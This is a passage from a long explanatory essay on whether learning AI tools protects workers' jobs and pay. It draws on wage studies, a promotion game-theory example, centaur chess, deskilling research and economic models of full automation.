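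No study so far has isolated whether learning to use AI makes a person less likely to lose work later. A convincing study might choose at random which workers to train, then follow both the trained and untrained groups for several years, including everyone who was dismissed or gave up looking for work. Without such a study, the claim that AI skills protect jobs is a reasonable guess from indirect evidence.

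Evidence on whole occupations gives some reason to doubt that guess. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) found that wages in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to barely exposed ones, and starting wages by almost 11 percent, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, fewer young workers but no comparable change in base pay, and it isn't clear why the results differ. In both studies, newcomers to exposed occupations did worse. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) presents research with a similar pattern: the extra pay that American graduates earn has fallen since 2022, after growing for four decades, and wage growth slowed most in exposed occupations.

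These findings don't contradict the premium in job adverts. AI skills may help an applicant get a job and earn more than other applicants, but they don't create more vacancies, and employers in the occupation may still hire fewer people or pay less overall.

### Two workers and one promotion

The applicant's gain is a relative advantage, and a small example shows what that does to the case for learning AI.

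Ana and Ben are coworkers competing for one promotion, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. Learning AI takes time and effort, which each counts as a loss of 1. If only one of them learns it, that person gets the promotion. If both or neither learn it, each has an even chance, worth 5 on average.

| Who learns AI | Ana's expected result | Ben's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
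| Only Ana | 9 | 0 |
| Only Ben | 0 | 9 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

Suppose Ana thinks Ben won't learn AI. She gets 9 if she learns it and 5 if she doesn't, so she should learn it. If she thinks he will, she gets 4 if she learns it and 0 if she doesn't, so she should still learn it. Ben can reason the same way. They both learn AI and each gets 4, when each would have got 5 if neither had learned it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

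The advice to learn AI was right for Ana and Ben each, but they were worse off when both followed it. In the same way, a career coach can truthfully tell every client that AI skills will improve their chances of promotion, even though the number of promotions stays the same.

The example leaves out that AI can make both of them more productive. Suppose it adds 4 to the output of each person who uses it. The result depends on how much of that the company passes on to them.

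| Share of the extra 4 that each user receives | Each worker's result if both learn AI | Compared with neither learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 worse |
| 1 | 5 | no change |
| 3 | 7 | 2 better |

Ana and Ben both gain from learning AI if each one's share of the extra output is worth more than what they gave up to learn it. The size of the promotion doesn't affect this, because one of them will get it either way. With a share of 3, Ana no longer needs to be ahead of Ben to benefit, and she would want him to learn AI too if they worked on the same projects.

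Two years after ChatGPT's release, Danish workers were close to the top row, at least in their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85 percent of the chatbot users they surveyed spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, while fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks or more leisure. Their employers, and perhaps their customers, got more work for the same wages. Still, learning to use a chatbot takes little effort, so a small pay rise or a more pleasant working day could leave a worker better off.

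The example also assumes that the company still wants two people. If AI let one of them do both jobs, or did both jobs itself, one or both could be out of work, rather than just miss a promotion.

### Who captures the gain

Sangeet Paul Choudary, who wrote *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* and the book *Reshuffle*, thinks the slogan makes people watch the wrong competitor. Ana watches Ben, her rival for a promotion, and both assume the promotion will still exist. Typists who learned word processing made the same mistake when they kept competing with one another while the job itself was disappearing. In another of Choudary's examples, a dockworker who worried about losing his job to a crane might find that shipping containers had moved the trade away from his port altogether.

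His second objection is that when everyone has the same tool, being productive with it is no longer scarce, so the financial gain goes to whoever controls something that the others need and can't easily get elsewhere. In farming that was often the landowner. In fast fashion, Choudary says, it is companies such as Shein, which decide what the factories make and when, while the factories and their workers get little of the benefit from working faster. He offers no figures for this, but the reasoning is standard economics, and it applies to the bookkeeper. Once every bookkeeper in town has an agent that matches receipts, her clients can ask for a lower fee and, if she refuses, switch to someone who will accept it.

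In that case, the clients capture the gain. Workers still benefit as customers, because they will pay less for other people's services. The companies that sell AI also take a share. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

People are sometimes the scarce resource. At the same firm, code became plentiful and too few people could judge it, which should have put good reviewers in a strong position to ask for more money. This kind of shortage is the best reason to think that some AI users will keep part of the gain, and it fits Benjamin Todd's advice to learn what AI makes more valuable. But within months the firm responded to the shortage by sending most of its pull requests to automated reviewers.

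Economic models differ on how the gains will spread because they are based on different assumptions about what AI does. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), some workers are perfect substitutes for AI, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Workers gain most if companies need them both to use AI and to build it. In Althoff and Reichardt's (2026) more optimistic model, AI raises average wages and reduces inequality whether progress is slow or fast, mainly because AI makes tasks simpler.

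Choudary expects the same levelling and dislikes it, because a tool that lets an average worker match an expert also removes the reason to pay the expert more. He, Althoff and Reichardt could all be right, since a trainee might welcome a tool that lets her do an experienced colleague's work, while the colleague might reasonably fear for his salary.

### Why it can still make sense to keep up

Ana still has a reason to learn AI, even though workers as a group gain nothing from the race. She would prefer that neither she nor Ben learned it, but she can't decide for him. If Ben is already learning, she gets 4 if she learns too, and if she refuses she loses the promotion and gets 0.

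A union can't easily stop its members from practising at home, but unlike Ana, it can bargain for a share of what the company gains, which would move everyone down the second table. This would help Ana and Ben together more than any amount of practice, because practice can only change which of them wins.

How much people lose by not using AI varies a great deal between jobs. Danish workers who avoided chatbots had not fallen behind in pay by the end of 2024, so the 0 in the table was too low for them. Other employers have since made avoiding AI much riskier. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, now calls effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools. Using AI would have protected those engineers from that dismissal, but not from losing their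 jobs if Coinbase had later decided that it needed fewer engineers.

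## How long skill with AI tools keeps its value

New AI models arrive every few months, so an engineer who learns a tool because their employer requires it will soon have to learn another. The third premise of the case for starting early is that some of what the engineer learned on the first tool will still be useful on later ones.

Whether it will depends on what the person learned. The bookkeeper who handed her receipt matching to an AI agent now has at least five abilities that help her use it:

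- Phrasing prompts. She knows which wording gets a good answer.
- Knowing one product. She knows its settings and limits, and how to connect it to her clients' bank accounts.
- Judging output. She can tell a correct set of accounts from one that only looks correct.
- Dividing and delegating work. She knows which jobs to hand over, how to describe them and when to check.
- Knowing her own field. She understands the tax rules, and she knows her clients.

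These probably won't lose value at the same rate. She also learned most of what she knows about bookkeeping before she used AI, so that knowledge isn't a benefit of starting early, although relying on AI could weaken it.

### Prompts and products

Skill at phrasing prompts has lost its value fastest. Early chatbots were sensitive to wording, and people collected tricks, such as telling the model to reason step by step. Some companies hired full-time "prompt engineers", and Anthropic advertised one such post in 2023 at up to $335,000 a year. Later models worked well with plain requests. Prompt engineering never became a common occupation, and writing prompts became a small part of other jobs.

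Michael Dickens builds a wider argument on this episode in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), published on the blog Philosophical Multicore. In 2023, "LLM whisperers" could get more out of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, than most users could. Others worked hard to learn the skill, but within a couple of years it gave little advantage because people could simply tell a model what they wanted.

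Dickens thinks people repeatedly make the mistake of planning around AI's current weaknesses. They notice that AI is good at one task and bad at another, so they find clever ways to use it for the first and do the second themselves. But AI couldn't write working code until 2021, and then only short snippets that a person had to check. By 2025 it could write code on its own. A plan that takes several years to produce results is therefore likely to fail, because the clever method will be obsolete and AI will be much better at the part reserved for people. Dickens doesn't claim to know which abilities AI will gain next.

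The whisperers are an unusually easy case for this argument. Developers wanted everyone to be able to use their products, so they had a strong reason to make special wording unnecessary. Knowledge of a particular product also loses its value quickly, because companies keep replacing their products. Skill at judging output may not lose its value as quickly. But developers also want models that can check their own work, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already sending most of its code to automated reviewers. Dickens's general point therefore extends beyond his example to judgement.

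### Chess players who worked with computers

Chess has the longest record of people working alongside machines that were overtaking them. World champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he tried a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a PC running the chess software of his choice. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov wrote in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games can't prove much, but his explanation is plausible, because a program that catches both players' blunders helps the one who blunders more.

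In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. Strong grandmasters entered with several machines each, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov attributed their win to skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players with a good process could beat a strong computer, and even strong players with computers and a worse process.

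Later research partly supports this encouraging story for people learning to direct AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) follows 112 players through three kinds of chess tournament. In conventional chess, people play alone. In "centaur" chess, they can consult a chess program, or engine, at any time. In engine chess, the program makes the moves, and people only choose, adjust and supervise it.

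In conventional chess, a player rated about 183 points higher was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. That advantage almost disappeared in centaur chess and engine chess. Skill at working with engines made a difference instead, and strong chess players were no more likely to have it than weak ones. Everyone also had less to gain, because draws rose from 39 percent of games in conventional chess to 54 percent in centaur chess and 77 percent in engine chess.

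Krakowski and colleagues compared players with one another, which leaves open how much better a team played than its engine would have played alone. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan examined this in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, using a newer engine to grade games that freestyle teams and unaided computers had played between 2005 and 2008. When he ranked performances by how often the moves matched the newer engine's choices, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by average size of error, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. People were probably still adding something in those years, though that depends on the measure.

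Nobody can give an exact date when human-computer teams stopped beating chess engines playing alone. At a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third. The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that the human's main job had been to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Engines then became so strong that this no longer helped. Choosing between programs has since become useful again, because engines now work on very different principles, but a program does the choosing. Researchers combined up to ten decision-making systems, starting from DeepMind's AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

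Human insight should have its best chance of mattering in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move. Top players routinely use engines, and the world championship finalists are presumably among the best in the world at using them. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) reports that 54 percent of the games in the 34th final, which began in December 2024, had finished and all of them were draws.

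A hard-working person could still occasionally improve on a chess engine, but not often enough to make a career of it. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time recommended castling, which kept White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could then block the position and draw, so he moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending that lay too far ahead for the engines to find.

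The method the amateurs used in 2005 thus kept its value for perhaps ten years. It outlasted any particular program they used, as supporters of early adoption would expect, but didn't last a whole career.

### How chess differs from other work

Chess has fixed rules and a result that everyone accepts, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. Most work isn't like that. Krakowski and colleagues acknowledge that business decisions usually involve more uncertainty. A client may not find out that a bookkeeper's advice was bad until the tax office writes three years later, and even then it may be hard to say whose fault it was.

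Chess players also have no information that the engine lacks, since both see the whole board, whereas the bookkeeper knows that one client is about to get divorced and that another always forgets to mention cash sales. She can tell the AI these things, but only if she knows they matter. For both reasons, people might go on improving an AI's bookkeeping long after it became better than them at most of the separate tasks.

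That doesn't guarantee her the ten years that freestyle players had. Chess engines improved at one game over several decades, whereas AI went from writing snippets of code to writing whole programs in about four years. Access to information may not protect her for long either, if clients let an agent read their email and bank records. Chess shows that skill in directing a machine can be valuable for a time and then lose its value, but she can't use it to predict how long her own skill will stay valuable.

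### The reply that judgement lasts

Many people who advise adopting AI tools accept that tricks and products go out of date. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay for general readers, calls advice to master a specific tool "perishable" but still recommends paying for a leading model and using it heavily. It argues that people who use AI for many kinds of work develop a sense of when it is reliable and when it is confidently wrong.

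*The Agent-Era Career* (Osmani, 2026) puts more weight on delegation. Addy Osmani, an engineer at Google for more than 14 years, tells readers to define the task, describe the finished result, decide how far to trust the agent, and check its work. He advises giving the agent the most freedom on small jobs that are easy to check and undo. Any good manager of people would recognise these rules, which is a reason to think they will outlast today's agents, but also to doubt that anyone needs years of practice with AI to learn them.

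Neither author measures whether such judgement carries over. Some evidence comes from Anthropic (2026), which analysed a sample of Claude conversations from the week in February when it released a new model, Opus 4.6. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap shrank to about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points when they also allowed for country, type of use and choice of model.

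The experienced users had started on older models, so if experience caused the difference, some of what they learned still helped with newer ones. But the difference may have other causes, because technically skilled people tend to sign up early and people who got poor results may have left before February. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Claude also judged which conversations succeeded, and it might rate clearly written requests more favourably. Even if experience explains the whole gap, 4 points is a small gain for six months or more of use, and newcomers may close the gap quickly, as late starters nearly did at the company He and colleagues studied.

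Perhaps more informatively, the experienced users were less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to go back and forth with Claude, revising as they went. An earlier Anthropic report, from January 2026, found that the education level of Claude's answers tended to match that of the user's request. Difficult questions naturally get difficult answers, so this doesn't prove that expertise improves the results. Still, it seems plausible that a bookkeeper who asks about a specific tax rule would get a more useful answer than someone who asks how to pay less tax.

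### Skill that people lose

If judgement and knowledge of a field last longest, it matters whether using AI weakens them. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in 2025. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning. The study covered 1,443 examinations, and the margin of error for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors may have come to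 depend on the software's on-screen marks, but nobody assigned patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

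| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. This suggests that the doctors did not lose skill and that the less experienced ones learned nothing lasting from the software. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

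Together, the two studies make a large, rapid loss of skill look less likely than it did from the Polish figures alone. But they cover only a few months to a couple of years, and the AI in them points things out while the doctor keeps looking, whereas an agent that does a whole job leaves its user much less to practise.

### Skill that people never form

Beginners have more at stake, because they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

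The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The average hides large differences in how people used it. Anthropic's summary of the trial sorts them into six groups:

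| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |

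The people who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it everything, and scored 26 points higher. They made many errors and fixed them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think making and fixing errors is also how the group without AI learned more.

Each group had only two to seven people, so the group scores are unreliable, and better programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted. The overall comparison between the half with AI and the half without is more reliable, because the study assigned people at random. That comparison is evidence against the idea that beginners become experts just by getting work done with AI.

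Data from outside the laboratory show the same pattern for some people but not for others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Skill generally grew more slowly where practice records showed stronger signs of a style associated with AI. People linked to the teams for two elite competitions showed no such slowdown. Among newer users who reached one of these, the university contest ICPC, those who had moved further towards the AI style tended to perform better than the others when working without AI. The study's explanation is that the elite programmers used AI to get more out of their practice while others used it to avoid practising, and that selection for the contests then favoured the first group. The study can't prove this because it observed people's records and did not assign anyone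 to use AI.

### When using AI builds expertise

Chess players have learned from computers for decades. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that players improved as chess computers gradually spread, because the machines could stand in for scarce human training partners. But the machines didn't make typically human mistakes, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes. Kasparov noted that Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster, at fifteen, stood until 1991, and that players then broke it twenty times in under two decades. He gave much of the credit to chess software and databases of past games.

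A teenager who uses a computer as a training partner has to choose every move herself, and she quickly finds out when one was bad. If she asked the computer for the best move each time, she would win more games but learn much less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across experiments on learning, in which AI often improves people's work while they have it but leaves their unaided ability the same or worse. The outcome depends heavily on how they use it.

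The design of the tool also matters. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used an AI system built for teaching gained more than those who used an ordinary assistant. The difference was about half a standard deviation, which would place an average learner above roughly 70 percent of the comparison group, but the plausible range was wide, from almost zero to about one standard deviation. The system's advantage over an ordinary model acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance.

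The same use of AI can have opposite effects on two people in one office. A bookkeeper who matched receipts by hand for years notices when an AI agent files a client's holiday under travel expenses. A trainee who has always left the matching to the agent may produce accounts that look like hers each month but miss the mistake. The agent saves the bookkeeper time on something she already knows how to do, while the trainee misses the practice that would have taught her to do it.

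Osmani recommends solving a few important problems without the agent and logging every suggestion it makes that looks wrong. The trainee could match one client's receipts by hand each month and compare her result with the agent's. This would make her slower, and an employer who counts only finished accounts might object. The practice would also be worthwhile only as long as somebody still needs to check the agent's work.

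## Why general-purpose systems would remove the user's advantage

A trainee who matches one client's receipts by hand is practising so that she can catch an AI agent's mistakes. A general-purpose system, which could do nearly all the tasks in most jobs and decide what to do next, would catch most of those mistakes itself. Critics of the advice to adopt AI tools think skilled users would then have very little to offer that employers or clients would pay for.

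### The objection in three steps

Their argument runs like this:

1. An employer or client has no reason to pay a person more than she adds to what AI would achieve alone.
2. A general-purpose system can also do the work of the person directing it. It can divide up a job, notice what went wrong and fix it.
3. So once such a system is cheap, someone who is good at directing AI adds little, and few people will pay for the skill.

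The first step is disputable because law, habit and loyalty sometimes lead people to pay for more than output. The second step follows from the definition of a general-purpose system, though people can still dispute whether anyone will build one.

Harys Dalvi (2025) argues in *Someone using AI won't take your job. AI will* that an agent is a competitor as well as a tool, because it can carry out a whole job from start to finish. By contrast, newspapers that learned to use the internet survived it, and some sold more than ever. If code becomes cheaper, companies will want more of it, but agents will write it. Dalvi says skill with the tools is "not a moat", because everyone can get the same tools and ask them for lessons. Agents can also use other AI systems, so even the work of using AI isn't reserved for people.

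Dalvi nevertheless tells readers to use AI, and even to let it do 90 percent of their work, provided they become superb at the remaining 10 percent. Dalvi also advises them to study their craft almost as if AI didn't exist. This is sensible advice for now, but it requires people to stay better than AI at something customers want, which a general-purpose system would make impossible for most of them. Dalvi admits that it "might sound like a losing game". Like Todd's argument that the next step is the same either way, this advice applies to the years before such a system arrives.

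### What a person adds

A person's marginal contribution is what the person and the AI achieve together, minus what the AI achieves alone. If an AI working alone produces accounts worth 60 to a client, and a bookkeeper working with it produces accounts worth 100, she adds 40. If a later model produces accounts worth 98 alone and still 100 with her help, her contribution falls to 2, even though she is as good at her job as before.

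Advice to adopt AI tools is about the value of skill with them, so it helps to add a novice who has barely used them to the example. The novice's figures are also invented.

| | AI alone | AI with a novice | AI with the bookkeeper | What the bookkeeper adds | Her lead over the novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 75 | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Later | 98 | 99 | 100 | 2 | 1 |

Her lead over the novice shrinks from 25 to 1. However much she put into learning to work with AI, a client choosing between them would hardly notice the difference.

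A small percentage improvement can still be worth a lot when the work itself is very valuable. If better AI let a user take on work worth 5,000 instead of 100, and she still improved it by 2 percent, she would add 100, which is more than she adds now. This could happen to someone who directs a large company's investments, but it is less likely for a bookkeeper, because her clients have a limited number of receipts to process.

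In The Atlantic, the economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google describe a 2025 study of 2,133 difficult medical cases. Doctors who reviewed an AI's suggestions before deciding were right in 15 to 20 percent more cases than an AI alone. The doctors and the AI caught some of each other's mistakes.

By contrast, a 2024 MIT study found that radiologists with access to CheXpert, a program that reads scans, did no better on average than without it, although the program alone did better than two-thirds of them. They often overruled it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. Many of them probably did worse with the program than it would have done alone. Learning when to trust it would have helped them a good deal, so the study supports some practice with current tools. But AI has improved since both studies, and neither shows how much a doctor will add to the next model.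 In chess, human players eventually added almost nothing to the programs they worked with.

### What happened to mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics gives an early view of this, because AI has recently become extremely good at it. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 23 November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as a group of villages that need cable. The paper's method finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. Earlier methods either used random choices or were very slightly slower.

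In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three authors as saying that the main ideas behind their argument were "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the argument carefully before simplifying and clarifying it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

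The authors did contribute by recognising a correct answer and making it easier to read, but this took knowledge of algorithms more than skill with AI. Someone who had practised prompting for a year but never studied algorithms could have received the same answer without knowing whether it was right.

Computers are also taking over some of the checking. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, about whether two related calculations differ greatly in difficulty. Both came with a version that the program Lean can check line by line, which Aaronson considers a much higher standard than journals normally require.

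Explanations of AI's proofs are still scarce. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found one so badly written that she asked an AI model to gather its claims from across the paper. She could imagine a heavenly future for mathematicians with creative ideas, which AI would help them check and carry out. In that future, AI would complement mathematicians. In the spanning-tree paper, the roles were nearly reversed, with AI providing the ideas and people checking them.

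Young mathematicians are already worried about their careers. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, published on 29 October. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, and only 9 percent said it had risen. Most (76 percent) expected tenured jobs to become harder to find, while 7 percent expected them to become easier to find.

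More than 60 percent of them paid for AI subscriptions themselves, and about 17 percent spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. DeepTech attributes the spending mainly to a fear of falling behind in the race to publish, the same race Ana and Ben were in.

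The survey recorded what people expected, and their careers may go better than they fear. It began as a small questionnaire by three MIT graduate students who wanted to tell their department about the trouble AI was causing, so worried people may have been more inclined to answer. The published figures also don't compare subscribers with everyone else, so they can't show whether paying the $200 helped anyone.

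Matt Baker, an established mathematician, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). He has used it to prove new theorems, write software and prepare teaching notes. A doctoral student could use it for the same work, but she still has to get hired, and the hiring committee may wonder what she adds.

### Why 99 percent automation differs from 100 percent

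A worker might reasonably hope that she will always be needed for some part of her job. If she is, she could do very well, even if that part is tiny.

Suppose machines take over a share *s* of the human work needed to prepare a set of accounts. Each set then takes 1 − *s* times as much human time as before. If human time is the only limit on production, each worker can finish 1/(1 − *s*) times as many sets.

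| Share of the work machines do | Human hours per set of accounts | Output per worker, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 |

At 100 percent, the formula would divide by zero. Output would no longer depend on how many people work, only on the number of machines and the resources needed to run them.

Todd describes a model of the whole economy, built by the research group Epoch AI, that shows how much this last step matters. On its standard assumptions, wages rise about tenfold and then plunge in the late 2030s, when machines take over the last human tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1 percent of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely, with everyone working on that 1 percent. The dates depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. The contrast between the two results is more informative, because only one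 assumption differs.

A pattern that holds for the whole economy may not hold for one occupation. If each bookkeeper can handle 100 times as many accounts and clients want only twice as many, a town that used to need fifty bookkeepers needs one. The other 49 would have to find work at bottlenecks in other trades. The number of bank tellers grew for two decades before online banking reduced it. According to Todd, partial automation made the textile industry in industrial Britain so productive that it employed many more people, and the decline came several generations later.

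A worker's bargaining power also depends on what the last 1 percent of the work is. Suppose an AI prepares a company's accounts, but the bank won't accept them unless a qualified accountant signs them. The accounts are worth 0 without her signature and 100 with it, so her marginal contribution is 100, even if signing takes ten minutes. If she only tidies the wording, the accounts are worth 99 without her, and she adds 1. Machines do 99 percent of the work in both cases, but she has much more bargaining power in the first. Even then, her power is limited if other accountants in town could sign instead.

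Full automation limits her pay. If a machine does her month's work equally well for $300, a client who cares only about the accounts will not pay her $301. She can still find work at $300 or less, but she will have to lower her price if the machine gets cheaper. Skill with AI doesn't raise the limit, because the machine already has that skill.

### How low wages could go

In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that the ceiling on wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. He is writing about an AI that can replace people in every task, including physical work and any new tasks people invent later. A general-purpose system wouldn't need to be quite that capable to remove the user's advantage.

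His argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

In the equation Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, and K is capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents *a* and *b* are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows. An AI that can do everything a worker can do counts as labour in this equation, so running a billion copies has the same effect as adding a billion workers.

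More capital and better technology push wages back up. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, and capital grows as fast as labour, wages stay the same. Barnett thinks the total is lower in reality, because production also needs land and other things that investment can't increase. The table uses illustrative values of 0.4 for both *a* and *b*, with the remaining 0.2 belonging to land.

| What changes | Wage, compared with before |
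|---|---|
| Labour, including AI, grows 100-fold | 6% |
| Labour and capital both grow 100-fold | 40% |
| Both grow 100-fold, and technology becomes 2.5 times as productive | 100% |

In this example, wages rise if technology improves by more than 2.5 times while the AI workforce is growing. Barnett thinks that could happen for many years, since AI would also do research. He doesn't expect it to last, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ after 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows, more AI means lower wages. A large enough population of AI systems could make land so expensive that a person's wages would not buy enough food.

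He put the chance that wages will crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045, and 2 in 3 before 2125. He calls these numbers guesses, and they can't be derived from the model alone. They depend mostly on the assumption that AI can replace people in every task. If that assumption is wrong, the economy may be in the 99 percent case, where wages keep rising.

Barnett is writing about wages. People could still avoid starving by living on investments, government support or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that many would live comfortably. But he doesn't model people who are good at using AI separately. Their wages fall with everyone else's, and their protection comes from income that doesn't depend on their work.

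### Whether comparative advantage would keep people in work

Some economists think there would be well-paid jobs for people even if AI were better than them at everything. Noah Smith bases this argument on comparative advantage in Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than someone else would, even if that other person could do it better. A busy executive may write better emails than her assistant and still leave them to him, because her time is worth more in negotiations.

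The IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* gives the example of an AI that could earn $1,000 an hour entering data or $10,000 an hour doing scientific research. Its owner will have it do research, which leaves the data entry to a person who is worse at it.

This works if AI systems are scarce. Suppose a person enters data at a tenth of the AI's speed, and an hour of her work is worth $100. If every available copy of the AI could earn $10,000 an hour doing research, nobody would use one for data entry, and she could earn up to $100 an hour. But if the owner can run another copy for $5 an hour, one copy can do the research while another enters the data. An employer would then pay her at most 50 cents an hour, because the AI could do the same amount of data entry for that price.

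Smith acknowledges that his argument needs lasting limits on AI, such as a shortage of computing power or a legal cap on the energy it may use. Such limits could exist, and governments could impose them. But Barnett points out that the world's supply of computing power has been doubling every few years. He also objects that comparative advantage only shows that people gain something from trade. For example, the woman earning 50 cents an hour has a comparative advantage in data entry but can't live on that wage.

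Even if Smith is right, AI users would not keep their advantage. People would do whatever work the owners of AI thought least worth using machines for, which might have nothing to do with directing AI. A year spent learning to manage agents could be useless preparation for the remaining jobs.

Smith also argues that AI may complement people, as electricity did. In 1900, nearly two decades after Edison built his first generating stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had tried replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor, which saved them little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they redesigned factories around many small motors, and this created new work for machine operators, planners and quality inspectors. Smith suspects that AI companies overlook such possibilities because it is much easier to imagine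 replacing an existing worker than to imagine a job nobody has done yet.

He may well be right about the next few years, and a person who knows the tools would be well placed to invent such a job. But a general-purpose system could take the new jobs as well as the old ones.

### Customers, laws and employers that keep people in jobs

Todd lists several reasons why people might keep jobs that AI could do. Parents may want a human nanny, and worshippers may want a human priest. Courts and building regulators may insist on a human lawyer or engineer they can hold responsible. Professional associations may lobby to keep AI out, and large organisations are slow to change.

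There are good reasons to doubt that every job would disappear as soon as AI could do it. Barnett's forecasts account for regulation and a preference for human workers. He also expects people to hesitate to trust AI with management and government decisions, which would keep some work for humans in the meantime.

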